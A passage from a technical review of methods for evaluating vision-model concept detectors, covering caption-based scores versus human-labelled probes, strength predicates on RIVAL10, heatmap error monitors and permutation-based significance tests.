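| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

No annotator does well on every dataset. Shapes3d is the hardest, even though it shows simple objects such as red cubes. Debole and colleagues suggest that this is because its images look unlike most photos on the web, and doubt that the models are unfamiliar with colours and shapes. CLIP's results on Shapes3d also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

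The CLIP row measures linear probes and gives little evidence of how well captions work. Cosines aren't yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each concept on CLIP's image embeddings and used its output as CLIP's annotation. On Shapes3d, they then kept only the highest-scoring option in each group, such as one wall colour. They also don't specify whether their macro averages include the "absent" answers. In the 1,000-photo example, including them would raise precision from 0.40 to 0.64, so these figures are better for comparing annotators on one dataset than for judging any of them in absolute terms.

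Grounding DINO's scores of 0.97 and 0.90 on CUB may partly reflect access to the species name. CUB's labels are set at the species level, so an annotator that is given the species has most of the information it needs to match them. The prompt for LLaVA began by naming the class in the image. Debole and colleagues (2026) describe prompting Grounding DINO with "both input and label pairs", which seems to mean that it received the species too. If so, the high scores on CUB are weak evidence that these models can detect a striped wing on an unidentified bird.

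Precision and recall also can't distinguish random mistakes from consistent ones, and the difference matters when a researcher trains a probe on model-made labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random mistakes can cancel out, while consistent ones, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, distort the learned direction. Suppose an annotator flips 20% of its "wheels" labels at random. Photos with wheels would still be labelled "present" four times out of five, and with enough photos a probe could learn the right rule. A second annotator with the same error rate might make all its mistakes on trucks whose wheels are hidden, and a probe trained on its labels would learn to repeat them. Researchers can check for consistent mistakes by looking at which photos the annotator gets wrong, but they need some human labels to do so.

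### Caption scores on three measures

The 2026 paper by Debole and colleagues gives a more direct test of captions. One method it tests, LaBo ("Language in a Bottle"), uses the cosine between CLIP's image embedding and the concept's text embedding as the concept score. LF-CBM, a label-free concept bottleneck model (CBM), trains a network to reproduce such cosines, and VLG-CBM trains one on Grounding DINO's annotations. The ordinary CBMs in the table learned from human labels. VH-CBM, the paper's own method, combines CLIP embeddings with labels for a few hundred images. Each cell gives macro F1 for the concepts, ROC AUC and calibration error, in that order.

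| Method | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.56 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.72 / 0.89 |
| LF-CBM | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.72 / 0.39 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.79 / 0.91 / 0.23 | 0.54 / 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.68 / 0.31 |
| CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.70 / 0.84 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.77 / 0.92 / 0.39 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.82 / 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.82 / 0.04 | 0.91 / 0.95 / 0.03 |
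| CBM, all training labels | 0.86 / 0.97 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.93 / 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.38 |

A ROC AUC of 0.66 means that a photo with the concept outscores a photo without it about two times in three. The caption scores therefore contain information, but they are too weak to rely on for a single photo. LaBo's macro F1 of 0.56 on CUB is not far above the 0.44 that always answering "absent" would score on a concept present in 20% of photos. These figures are averages over dozens of concepts, and some captions surely do much better than others, so anyone using a particular direction needs the result for that concept.

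The 2025 preprint reports much lower "AUC" figures for LaBo: 0.25 on CUB, 0.38 on CelebA and 0.31 on Shapes3d. These are probably areas under the precision-recall curve, although Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve. An ROC AUC of 0.25 would mean that a photo without the attribute scores higher than a photo with it three times out of four, so reversing the scores would produce a fairly good detector. Under the precision-recall reading, random rankings would score about 0.20 on CUB, 0.22 on CelebA and 0.14 on Shapes3d. LaBo's F1 for naming the bird species is 0.27 in both papers, so the method doesn't seem to have changed much. Whatever the explanation, the 2025 figures aren't comparable with the ROC AUCs from 2026.

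LaBo's calibration errors have a simple pattern. They are close to one minus the share of "present" labels, which is 0.80 on CUB, 0.78 on CelebA and 0.86 on Shapes3d. A detector that gave nearly every image a probability near 1 would produce exactly this. This is a scaling problem, since nothing in CLIP's training makes a cosine the probability that a concept is present. A common repair is to fit two numbers, a and b, on labelled photos and convert the score s to

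p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

As long as a is positive, the order of the photos stays the same, and so does ROC AUC. The adjustment can correct probabilities that are too high overall, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

Human labels don't guarantee good calibration either. The fully supervised CBM has a ROC AUC of 0.99 on Shapes3d but a calibration error of 0.38. Debole and colleagues gave rare concepts extra weight in training when a dataset was unbalanced, which tends to raise the predicted probabilities and may explain much of the error.

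### A remedy with 340 labelled images

The idea behind VH-CBM is that CLIP's embeddings may group images sensibly even where CLIP scores those images poorly against captions. If two bird photos have nearly the same embedding and a person has labelled one "striped wing", the other probably has a striped wing too. VH-CBM uses a Gaussian process to extend human labels to images with similar embeddings. This statistical model predicts a value at a new point from the labelled points around it, and its predictions become less certain as those points get further away.

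It measures closeness between two embeddings a and b with a kernel:

K(a, b) = α² × exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2ρ²))

Fitting the model sets α and ρ. When α is 1, a labelled image at distance ρ has a similarity of 0.61, and one at distance 3ρ has a similarity of only 0.01, so it has almost no influence. When concepts exclude each other, such as red and blue as the colour of one object, the method predicts them jointly, so confidence in one lowers the probability of the others.

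Debole and colleagues started with 40 fully labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. In each round they drew 95 new images and collected labels only for the image-concept pairs the model was least certain about. On CelebA, they chose 2,340 of 3,705 pairs, as many as 60 fully labelled faces would contain. This selection improved macro F1 by only 0.01 compared with choosing images at random, with scores of 0.82 instead of 0.81 on CUB and 0.69 instead of 0.68 on CelebA.

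The gains over caption scores are still large. On CUB, ROC AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.92 and calibration error drops from 0.80 to 0.02. Much of the improvement in calibration comes from the Gaussian process, not just the labels, since linear probes trained on CLIP embeddings with equally few labels had calibration errors of 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA. On Shapes3d, though, the probes did slightly better, with an error of 0.02 against 0.03 for the Gaussian process.

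Labelling 340 bird photos for 112 attributes takes 38,080 separate judgements. Debole and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking concept F1 on a validation set, which has about 1,200 photos for CUB and 5,000 for CelebA. A team starting without any labels would need some for this step too, or would have to use settings from someone else's work.

The resulting detector compares each image with many labelled ones and can follow a curved boundary. It therefore isn't a concept direction, and its success doesn't validate the "striped wing" caption or any other single vector. It also doesn't need a text encoder. With embeddings from DINOv3, a model trained on images alone, macro F1 on CUB was 0.89, higher than with CLIP.

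The paper includes a medical dataset, Derma, with about 10,000 images of skin lesions. On Derma, LaBo's ROC AUC was 0.57 and VH-CBM's was 0.88 with CLIP embeddings. The result shows that a few hundred expert labels can make up for poor captions in medicine. But the seven "concepts" that an expert assigned are diagnoses (types of lesion) rather than visible signs such as an irregular border, and the final task is to classify the lesion as benign or malignant. The result therefore doesn't show that a detector agrees with dermatologists about what is visible on the skin.

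### Is the caption wrong, or is the information missing?

When a text-derived direction scores badly, a linear probe on the same embeddings can help show whether the embeddings lack the information or the caption produced the wrong direction.

The procedure is to train the probe on one set of labelled photos, then score the probe and the caption on the same test photos with the same measure. If the caption's ROC AUC is 0.60 and the probe's is 0.90, the embedding contains information that the caption misses, and better wording or a learned direction may help. If both score near 0.60, rewording the caption is unlikely to improve the detector enough to make it useful.

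A poor result from a probe is weaker evidence than a good one, however. The embedding may contain the concept in a form that no straight boundary captures, the test labels may be noisy, or the probe may have had too few examples. A concept in 2% of photos appears in only about seven of 340, and a probe with hundreds of weights can fit those seven perfectly without learning a pattern that holds for other photos.

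*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives results that allow this comparison on six datasets with the same version of CLIP. The table compares LF-CBM, which learns from caption scores, with PCBM-CAV, which learns a direction for each concept from human-labelled images.

| Dataset and concepts | ROC AUC, captions | ROC AUC, labels | Average precision, captions | Average precision, labels |
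|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS, 133 object parts | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part, 34 object parts | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| MonuMAI, 15 architectural elements | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| FunnyBirds, 26 parts of synthetic birds | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| CUB, 312 bird attributes | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| CelebA, 38 face attributes | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Directions learned from human labels outperform caption-based ones on all six datasets, and the gap in ROC AUC is at least 0.18 on five of them. LM4CV, another caption-based method in the study, stays within four percentage points of LF-CBM on both measures. So for most of these concepts, CLIP's embeddings contain a good deal of information that isn't captured by using captions. FunnyBirds may be an extreme case because its concepts are variants of cartoon parts, including nine kinds of tail, and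 it's hard to think of a caption that would identify one of them.

The first row also shows why researchers should report both areas. A ROC AUC of 0.68 on PACO-LVIS looks similar to the caption results elsewhere, but average precision is only 0.11. The average part is visible in roughly 3% of the test images, so even at a modest false-positive rate, false positives far outnumber correct detections.

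Two choices may account for some of the gap. LF-CBM learns to imitate caption scores instead of using them directly. Yan and colleagues also gave a constant score to any concept that a method had left out, which pulls that method's average ROC AUC towards 0.5. However, the difference of 0.30 on PACO-LVIS seems too large for these choices to explain all of it.

The gap is smallest on CUB, where the best of the 13 concept bottleneck methods that Yan and colleagues tested still reached only 0.78. VH-CBM had a ROC AUC of 0.92 on CUB, and Debole and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on all the concept labels came within about three points of VH-CBM's macro F1 of 0.82. The two studies used different models, attributes and labels. Yan and colleagues tested against labels for each photo, while Debole and colleagues used species-level labels. A probe can score well on species-level labels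 just by recognising the species. This would explain at least part of the difference, and it makes a high score on those labels poor evidence that an embedding encodes an attribute such as wing colour.

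## Testing the order of concepts with strength predicates

The measures so far compare different images on one concept. Mangal and colleagues proposed comparing two concepts on one image instead. On a photo of a truck, for example, "wheels" should score higher than "ears". People only have to say which concepts belong to which class, not label individual photos.

### The predicate

A strength predicate is the statement that one concept scores higher than another on a given image. The predicate wheels > ears is true when

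cos(z, w) > cos(z, e)

where z is the image's embedding and w and e are the averaged caption embeddings for "wheels" and "ears". The length of z appears on both sides and cancels. If ŵ and ê are the two directions rescaled to length one, the condition becomes

z · (ŵ − ê) > 0

The predicate is therefore a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between two concept directions and whose threshold is always zero. If ŵ is (0.8, 0.6) and ê is (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.2, −0.2), and the predicate holds for any image whose first coordinate is larger than its second.

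This design has the advantage of removing offsets that belong to the image. Some photos score high on almost any caption, and *SPARC* (Miller, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this image-level bias when recognising several objects in one photo. *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 100 photos of dogs and 100 of people. Given a photo, CLIP chose correctly between the captions "dog" and "person" 99.5% of the time, yet many dog photos scored higher on "person" than photos of people did. An offset that raises both captions' scores on a photo cancels when CLIP chooses between captions, but not when it ranks photos.

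The same result limits what a strength predicate can show. The predicate person > dog could hold for every photo of a person even if the "person" score were a poor way to search for people, so a detector that applies a threshold to one score still needs its own test.

### From attribute labels to 522 predicates

Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10's 18 attributes as concepts. They applied the 70% rule described earlier to the dataset's labels to decide which concepts were relevant to each class. Each pair of a relevant and an irrelevant concept gives a predicate. The table uses the relevant concepts listed in a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025).

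| Class | Relevant concepts | Relevant × irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| Cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
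| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| Frog | wet | 1 × 17 = 17 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Total | | 522 |

Some of these expectations are odd. "Wet" is the only relevant concept for frogs, so it is expected to outscore "coloured eyes" on every frog photo, even a close-up of a frog's eyes. The 70% rule doesn't justify Mangal and colleagues' claim that an ideal concept map would satisfy every sensible predicate with probability 1. If 75% of a class's photos show one concept and 60% independently show another, then 30% show only the first and 15% show only the second. A correct map should violate the predicate on that 15%, and the labels don't determine which concept should score higher on the remaining 55%, which show both concepts or neither.

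### Results for CLIP and for a mapped ResNet18

The satisfaction probability of a predicate is the share of a class's test photos on which it holds. Mangal and colleagues show these probabilities for trucks and cars as coloured grids, without giving the numbers. For trucks, the probabilities were consistently high except for predicates involving "text". They report similar results for cars and the other classes, and call this strong evidence that CLIP provides a high-quality representation of the concepts.

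The captions may explain the failure of "text". The templates produce phrases such as "a photo of many text", and people who caption a truck photo probably seldom mention its lettering. All 12 truck predicates that begin with "text" use the same direction, so one low score can make them all fail, which is closer to one failure than to twelve separate ones.

Mangal and colleagues also tested the ResNet18 classifier through the affine map described earlier, which had an R² of 0.786, and found similar trends in the satisfaction rates. Hu and colleagues used the same models and reported more detail for the 474 of 502 test trucks that the ResNet18 classified correctly. The predicates metallic > tail, text > tail and text > horns did poorly, while tail > beak held at a high rate, although trucks have neither. Hu and colleagues suggest that other concepts in the photos or dependencies between concepts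 may be responsible. The score for "tail" might also rise with tailgates and tail lights, or the captions for "tail" might score higher than those for "beak" on most photos.

The map doesn't align the two spaces exactly. Besides the plane that the ResNet18 mistook for a ship, Mangal and colleagues show a ship that it classified as a frog. CLIP's classification rule gives "ship" for CLIP's own embedding of the photo and "frog" for the mapped one. R² is also a poor guide to individual concepts, because it summarises the fit of the whole embedding. Canizales and colleagues mapped embeddings of hand-picked photos into CLIP's space and back, and applied a linear probe for horns before and after. The probe's average output fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for a ResNet18, and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19, another image classifier.

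### From satisfaction rates to formal verification

Mangal and colleagues tried to prove statements such as "whenever the model predicts truck, wheels > ears holds", but only for predicates that held on more than 95% of training photos. They call these predicates "statistically significant", which here means only that they passed the 95% cut-off, not that they passed a hypothesis test.

The experiment on CLIP itself covered 37 of the 72 possible predicates for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars. "Text" can account for at most 12 of the 35 truck predicates left out. At least 23 others therefore seem to have held on 95% of training trucks or fewer, so the description "consistently high" is somewhat overstated.

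To prove a property, a solver searches for a counterexample, such as an embedding that the model classifies as a truck but that scores higher for "ears" than for "wheels". If the region searched contains no counterexample, the property holds throughout it. The search takes seconds because the predicate and the model's last layer are both linear. The region has to be limited because most possible inputs to a vision model don't look like anything recognizable.

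For CLIP, the region was a box around the average truck or car embedding. Each of the 512 coordinates could vary by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations. The solver found counterexamples to every property. The largest violations, measured as inner products, grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

For the ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues built boxes from the range of each embedding coordinate, first over all images the model classified as trucks, then over only the correctly classified ones, and finally over smaller groups that activated neurons in similar patterns. Tighter boxes generally had smaller violations. Among the truck properties, rectangular > patterned came closest to holding, while wheels > coloured eyes had a large violation. Three of the small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied every property, but each contained only a single embedding,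 so proving a property for one of them was the same as checking it on one image.

Boxes describe real images crudely because they include combinations of coordinates that no image produces. If two coordinates always rise together from 0 to 1 in truck photos, the box around those photos also contains (0, 1), which no truck photo produces. With 512 coordinates, a box contains a vast number of such combinations. Mangal and colleagues likewise attribute many violations to noise in the region, so a counterexample isn't necessarily evidence of a fault in the model.

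A successful proof that wheels > ears would still be a statement about vectors. If the "wheels" direction actually responds to trucks, the proof would be about trucks, not wheels. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map. The evidence that the "wheels" direction represents wheels comes from the satisfaction rates.

### What a high satisfaction rate rules out

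The paper gives no baseline for these rates. A map that ignores the image and always ranks the 18 concepts in the same order would satisfy all 72 truck predicates and all 45 car predicates on every photo if it put "wheels", "metallic" and "rectangular" first, then "text", "long" and "tall", and then the other twelve. High rates for trucks and cars, the two classes shown in the paper's grids, could therefore come from a map that doesn't use the image at all.

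A fixed order does less well across all ten classes, because the predicates for cats rank ears above metallic and those for cars rank metallic above ears. The best fixed order ranks concepts by the number of classes they are relevant to, and it satisfies 362 of the 522 predicates, or 69%. An average rate well above 69% across the ten classes would show that the scores respond to the image. The reported results for the other classes suggest that CLIP's scores do respond, but how much is unclear without the figures.

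Real caption scores contain a fixed preference for some concepts on every photo, because the average photo scores higher on some captions than on others. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) found that a word's average score over images correlates with its frequency in a large set of web captions. Subtracting each caption's average score over random images removed the statistically significant correlation.

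The effect of subtracting an average depends on which images are in it. *CARPRT* (2026) found that this kind of subtraction clearly helped an older method for weighting captions, but that using averages from the test images alone made CARPRT's own method slightly less accurate. Other corrections can create a head start. According to *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), shifting embeddings to close the gap between images and text adds a fixed amount to each caption's score, which makes a classifier predict some classes too often. Centring the embeddings removes most of the head start, at least for images like those in the average. Canizales and colleagues centred their embeddings, but Mangal and colleagues did not.

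Class membership is harder to remove. Nine of the 12 concepts that are irrelevant to trucks are animal features, such as ears, horns and a mane. A map can satisfy the 54 truck predicates that involve these features just by recognising a vehicle. A map could also identify the class and then give high scores to the concepts in that class's row of the table above. It would satisfy every predicate whenever it got the class right. CLIP correctly classifies 98.79% of RIVAL10's test photos, so this map would have an average satisfaction rate of about 99% without detecting wheels. A near-perfect rate is therefore weak evidence that CLIP detects wheels.

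### One predicate with an interval and a control

To see what a better report would look like, suppose wheels > ears holds on 482 of the 502 truck test photos, a rate p of 0.960. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the rate among all similar photos:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 502 and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence (not the embedding z from before). The interval is 93.9% to 97.4%. Since it includes 95%, this sample doesn't establish that the true rate is above 95%. The simpler formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) gives almost the same interval here, but its interval has zero width when a predicate holds on every photo. With 502 successes out of 502, the Wilson interval is 99.2% to 100%.

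The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of photos, not the choice of captions or errors in the labels. With 522 predicates, some rates will look impressive by chance. The predicates also aren't independent, because each photo supplies only 18 scores.

A control shows how much of the 96% is a head start. The researcher can test the same predicate on photos that show neither wheels nor ears, such as photos of ships. If wheels > ears holds on 440 of 500 ship photos, or 88%, the result for trucks looks much less impressive. The difference between the two rates is

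0.080 ± 1.96 × √(0.960 × 0.040/502 + 0.880 × 0.120/500) = 0.080 ± 0.033

The predicate holds more often on truck photos, by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. This is good evidence that the scores respond to something in those photos, but the effect is much smaller than "96%" suggests. If the predicate had held on only 10% of ship photos, a head start could not explain the result.

Another control subtracts each caption's average score before comparing the two concepts. The average should come from a separate set of photos with equal numbers from each class, chosen before anyone sees the results. Neither control can distinguish a wheel detector from a truck detector. That requires comparing trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels.

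### Heatmaps that locate faults and flag errors

Hu and colleagues used the predicates for debugging. For each class, they made an 18 × 18 heatmap in which each cell gives the rate at which one concept outscores another. The 324 cells contain only 153 distinct comparisons, because 18 cells compare a concept with itself and the rest form pairs of opposites, such as ears > wheels and wheels > ears.

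Hu and colleagues first asked whether each of the ResNet18's errors came from its encoder, which produces the embedding, or its head, the final layer that chooses a class. The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test photos, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. For each of these 145 photos, they mapped the ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space and applied CLIP's classification rule. They attributed the error to the head if the rule gave the right class (84 photos) and to the encoder if it didn't (61 photos).

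To check the method, they damaged known parts of the network by randomising some weights. The method attributed 91% of errors to the encoder when the damage was spread through the encoder, and 98% to the head when the damage was in the head. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it attributed 28% of errors to the encoder. The method uses captions for classes, such as "truck", so its successes are not evidence that it works for concepts such as "wheels".

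The heatmaps were meant to show which concepts were involved in the errors. Of the misclassified trucks, eight had encoder errors and 14 had head errors. The average cell differed from its value for correctly classified trucks by 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. Hu and colleagues explain that a faulty encoder violates more predicates, but small samples would produce a similar pattern. If a predicate's true rate were 0.5 for all trucks, its observed rate would be off by an average of 0.14 in a group of eight and 0.10 in a group of 14. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the model has trouble with wheels and text, based on cells that differ by 0.25 to 0.45, which is two to four photos in a group of eight.

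They also used heatmaps to flag errors while the model was running. Each class had one reference heatmap from correctly classified photos and another from faulty cases. The faulty cases were either ordinary misclassifications or adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the model. The program set cells with a rate of at least 60% to one and the rest to zero. It then made a similar grid for each new photo and flagged the photo if its grid overlapped more with the faulty reference.

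Hu and colleagues summarise the result as about 80% detection accuracy for both kinds of error, but their detailed results vary widely. PGD, FGSM and FAB are methods for making adversarial images, and L∞ and L2 are two ways of limiting the size of the changes.

| Type of error | Faulty images flagged | Sound images passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 68% | 79% |
| FAB, L∞ | 68% | 95% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 74% | 94% |
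| Mixture of attacks | 63% | 85% |
| PGD, L2 | 10% | 92% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16% | 95% |

For the first three attacks, 80% is a fair summary if both columns count equally. The low figure for the L2 attack matters less, since the ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. For ordinary misclassifications, the overall rate of 16% is poor. But the rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, and no weighted average of them could be 16%, so the total must come from a different calculation or contain an error. The class figures are also very uncertain, because the test had only about 40 misclassified photos, or four per class.

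If the totals are right, the monitor is less accurate than a program that never raises an alarm. The ResNet18 misclassifies about 3.3% of photos, so that program would be right 96.7% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for the monitor. Only about one in ten of the monitor's alarms would flag an actual misclassification. Hu and colleagues chose the 60% cut-off because it gave the highest detection accuracy, and they don't mention using separate photos to choose it.

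The program's successes show that the 18 scores contain information about whether an image is faulty, but even a much better detection rate would not be evidence that the concept names are right. The program compares grids cell by cell and never uses the names, so it would flag the same photos if somebody swapped the labels "wheels" and "ears" throughout. Scores on 18 random directions might also contain information about faults, just as random directions preserved accuracy in the concept bottleneck models that Schmalwasser and colleagues studied. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show whether the captions help detection.

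## Testing whether agreement exceeds chance

A detector with no information will sometimes reach a ROC AUC of 0.55 through luck with the test photos. To judge whether luck is a plausible explanation, a researcher states a null hypothesis, which is a precise claim that there is nothing to find, and calculates the p-value, which is how often a result at least as good as the observed one would occur if that hypothesis were true. The choice of null hypothesis matters because a low p-value is evidence against that hypothesis only, and other uninteresting explanations may still account for the result.

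### Shuffled labels and the Mann-Whitney test

The usual null hypothesis is that the scores are unrelated to the labels. A permutation test simulates this by keeping each photo's score fixed, shuffling the labels among the photos and measuring agreement again. In the earlier example, the detector ranked the five photos metallic, plain, plain, metallic, plain, for a ROC AUC of 0.67. Four of the ten ways to assign two "metallic" labels to five photos give an AUC of at least 0.67, so the p-value is 0.4. Even a perfect ranking would have a p-value of 0.1, so five photos are too few for any result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

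With 1,000 photos there are too many arrangements to list, so the researcher draws B shuffles at random and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the observed agreement) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the same formula and notes that it is valid for any number of shuffles B, though B limits how small p can be. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

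Restricting the shuffles can rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measures how similarly two models arrange the same words. It shuffles word labels only among words of equal length, so length can't explain the result. A researcher whose photos come from two websites could shuffle labels only within each website to rule out the website as an explanation.

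For ROC AUC, a formula can replace the shuffling. The Mann-Whitney test counts the pairs in which a photo with the concept outscores a photo without it, with ties counting half. If U is that count, and there are n₁ photos with the concept and n₀ without it, then

AUC = U / (n₁ × n₀)

The Mann-Whitney statistic and ROC AUC are therefore the same measure on different scales. Under the null hypothesis, AUC averages 0.5, and without ties its standard error is

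√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

### Significant but nearly useless

With 200 metallic photos and 800 plain ones, the standard error is √(1,001 / 1,920,000), or about 0.023. An AUC of 0.55 is 2.2 standard errors above 0.5, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. This is significant by the usual convention, but the detector is nearly useless. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 160 of the plain photos will flag about 51 of the metallic ones. Precision is then 24%, compared with 20% for picking photos at random.

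The p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the number of photos. With 2,000 metallic photos and 8,000 plain ones, even an AUC of 0.515 would have a p-value of about 0.04.

A confidence interval shows effect size and precision separately. For the AUC of 0.55, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.505 to 0.595. This excludes 0.5, but it also excludes any AUC high enough to make the detector useful. A better test sets a minimum useful AUC beforehand, such as 0.75, and requires the whole interval to lie above it. With the same 1,000 photos, an AUC of 0.80 would pass, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.84. An AUC of 0.78 would narrowly fail, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.82, even though it is 12 standard errors above chance.

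### Random directions, unrelated words and untrained models

A truck detector will beat shuffled labels for "wheels" easily, because trucks have wheels. Other null hypotheses set a higher bar.

| Null | How to simulate it | What a low p-value counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Keep the scores and shuffle the labels | The scores are unrelated to the labels |
| Random directions | Keep the labels and score the photos with random vectors | An arbitrary direction would do as well |
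| Unrelated words | Keep the labels and put other words into the same caption templates | An arbitrary caption would do as well |
| Untrained model | Repeat the whole procedure on copies with random weights | The agreement needed no training |

Random directions are a harder test than shuffled labels because image embeddings cluster by content. Almost any direction will separate trucks from dogs to some extent, in one order or the other. Suppose random directions have AUCs between 0.3 and 0.7 for "wheels". A caption with an AUC of 0.66 would then be seven standard errors above the mean for shuffled labels but well within the range for random directions.

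Such controls are common in research on explaining models. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 15 works that test explanations against random or naive ones. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) examines whether embeddings move in a consistent direction when a concept changes, such as the number of objects in a picture. It compares matched pairs of images with a baseline of random pairs, using a t-test corrected for multiple tests. CLIP models beat the baseline in most comparisons, including those where the direction came from one kind of image and the test pairs from another. However, this baseline is fairly easy to beat because random pairs differ in many ways at once. Pairs that differ only in some other concept would be a stricter baseline.

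Random vectors also don't resemble caption embeddings, which occupy their own region of the space. Using unrelated words as the baseline avoids this problem. The researcher puts several hundred other words into the templates used for "wheels", scores the photos with each, and counts how many match or beat the real caption. The list needs to be final before anyone sees the results, because the choice of words determines how hard the test is. "Wheels" should beat "Tuesday" and "generous", but it may well lose to "truck" or "road". Bux and colleagues' inapplicable adjective pairs, on which models still agreed slightly, served a similar purpose.

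Comparison with an untrained model matters most for linear probes, which can use any information that a network passes along from its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. On 1,000 sentences, the probes beat guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the untrained copies. For probes that identified parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model were significantly better. Much of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. Colour probably survives an untrained image network in the same way, so a probe for "red" could succeed even on an untrained network.

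In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), features in three untrained language models had average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. An AUC of 0.68 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but one of the untrained models averaged that much. But the study used only one set of random weights per model, and with one comparison the formula for p can't give a value below 1/2.

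*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* shows how much the choice of null matters. In every comparison between models, agreement was higher than in all of the label shuffles, even when one of the models was an untrained vision model. Comparing against shuffled labels therefore couldn't show how much of the agreement was due to training.

Comparing a probe with untrained copies of the model tests whether its agreement with people comes from the model's training, so a probe that fails to beat those copies may still agree well with people. This control adds little for text-derived directions, because an untrained text encoder turns a caption such as "metallic" into an effectively random direction, unrelated to metallic photos. Zhao and colleagues' rotation null tests for structure in the whole space rather than for any named concept.

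### Photos of one class are not independent

The formulas so far treat photos as independent evidence, but photos of the same class resemble each other. A direction that gives one truck photo a high score will probably give the others high scores too. The problem is worst when photos of a class also share their labels, as in the species-level version of CUB.

Suppose the 1,000 photos consist of ten classes of 100, and only trucks and cars have the label "wheels". A direction that scores every truck and car above every other photo has an AUC of 1, and shuffling the labels photo by photo gives a tiny p-value. But a direction that ranked the classes at random would put those two on top once in 45 tries on average, because there are 45 ways to choose two classes from ten. Shuffling the labels among whole classes gives the correct p-value of 1/45, or 0.022, and no direction could get a lower one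 on this dataset.

A rough formula shows how much information is lost. If each class has m photos, and the scores of two photos from the same class have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 100 photos per class and a within-class correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 30.7. The standard error grows by the square root of that factor, from 0.023 to about 0.13, so an AUC of 0.70 is only 1.6 standard errors above chance.

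The researcher can get a confidence interval by bootstrapping whole classes. With CUB, this means drawing 200 times at random from the 200 species, with replacement, and calculating AUC on all the photos of the species drawn. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method also works when labels differ within a class, but it needs a fair number of classes. In the ten-class example, about one draw in nine would contain neither trucks nor cars. RIVAL10 also has only ten classes, so even its 26,484 photos are weak evidence about how a detector would perform on other kinds of object.

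### Comparing two detectors on the same photos

Researchers often want to know whether one detector is better than another, for instance whether averaging ten captions works better than using one. Both detectors score the same photos, and some photos are hard for both, so researchers should compare the detectors photo by photo.

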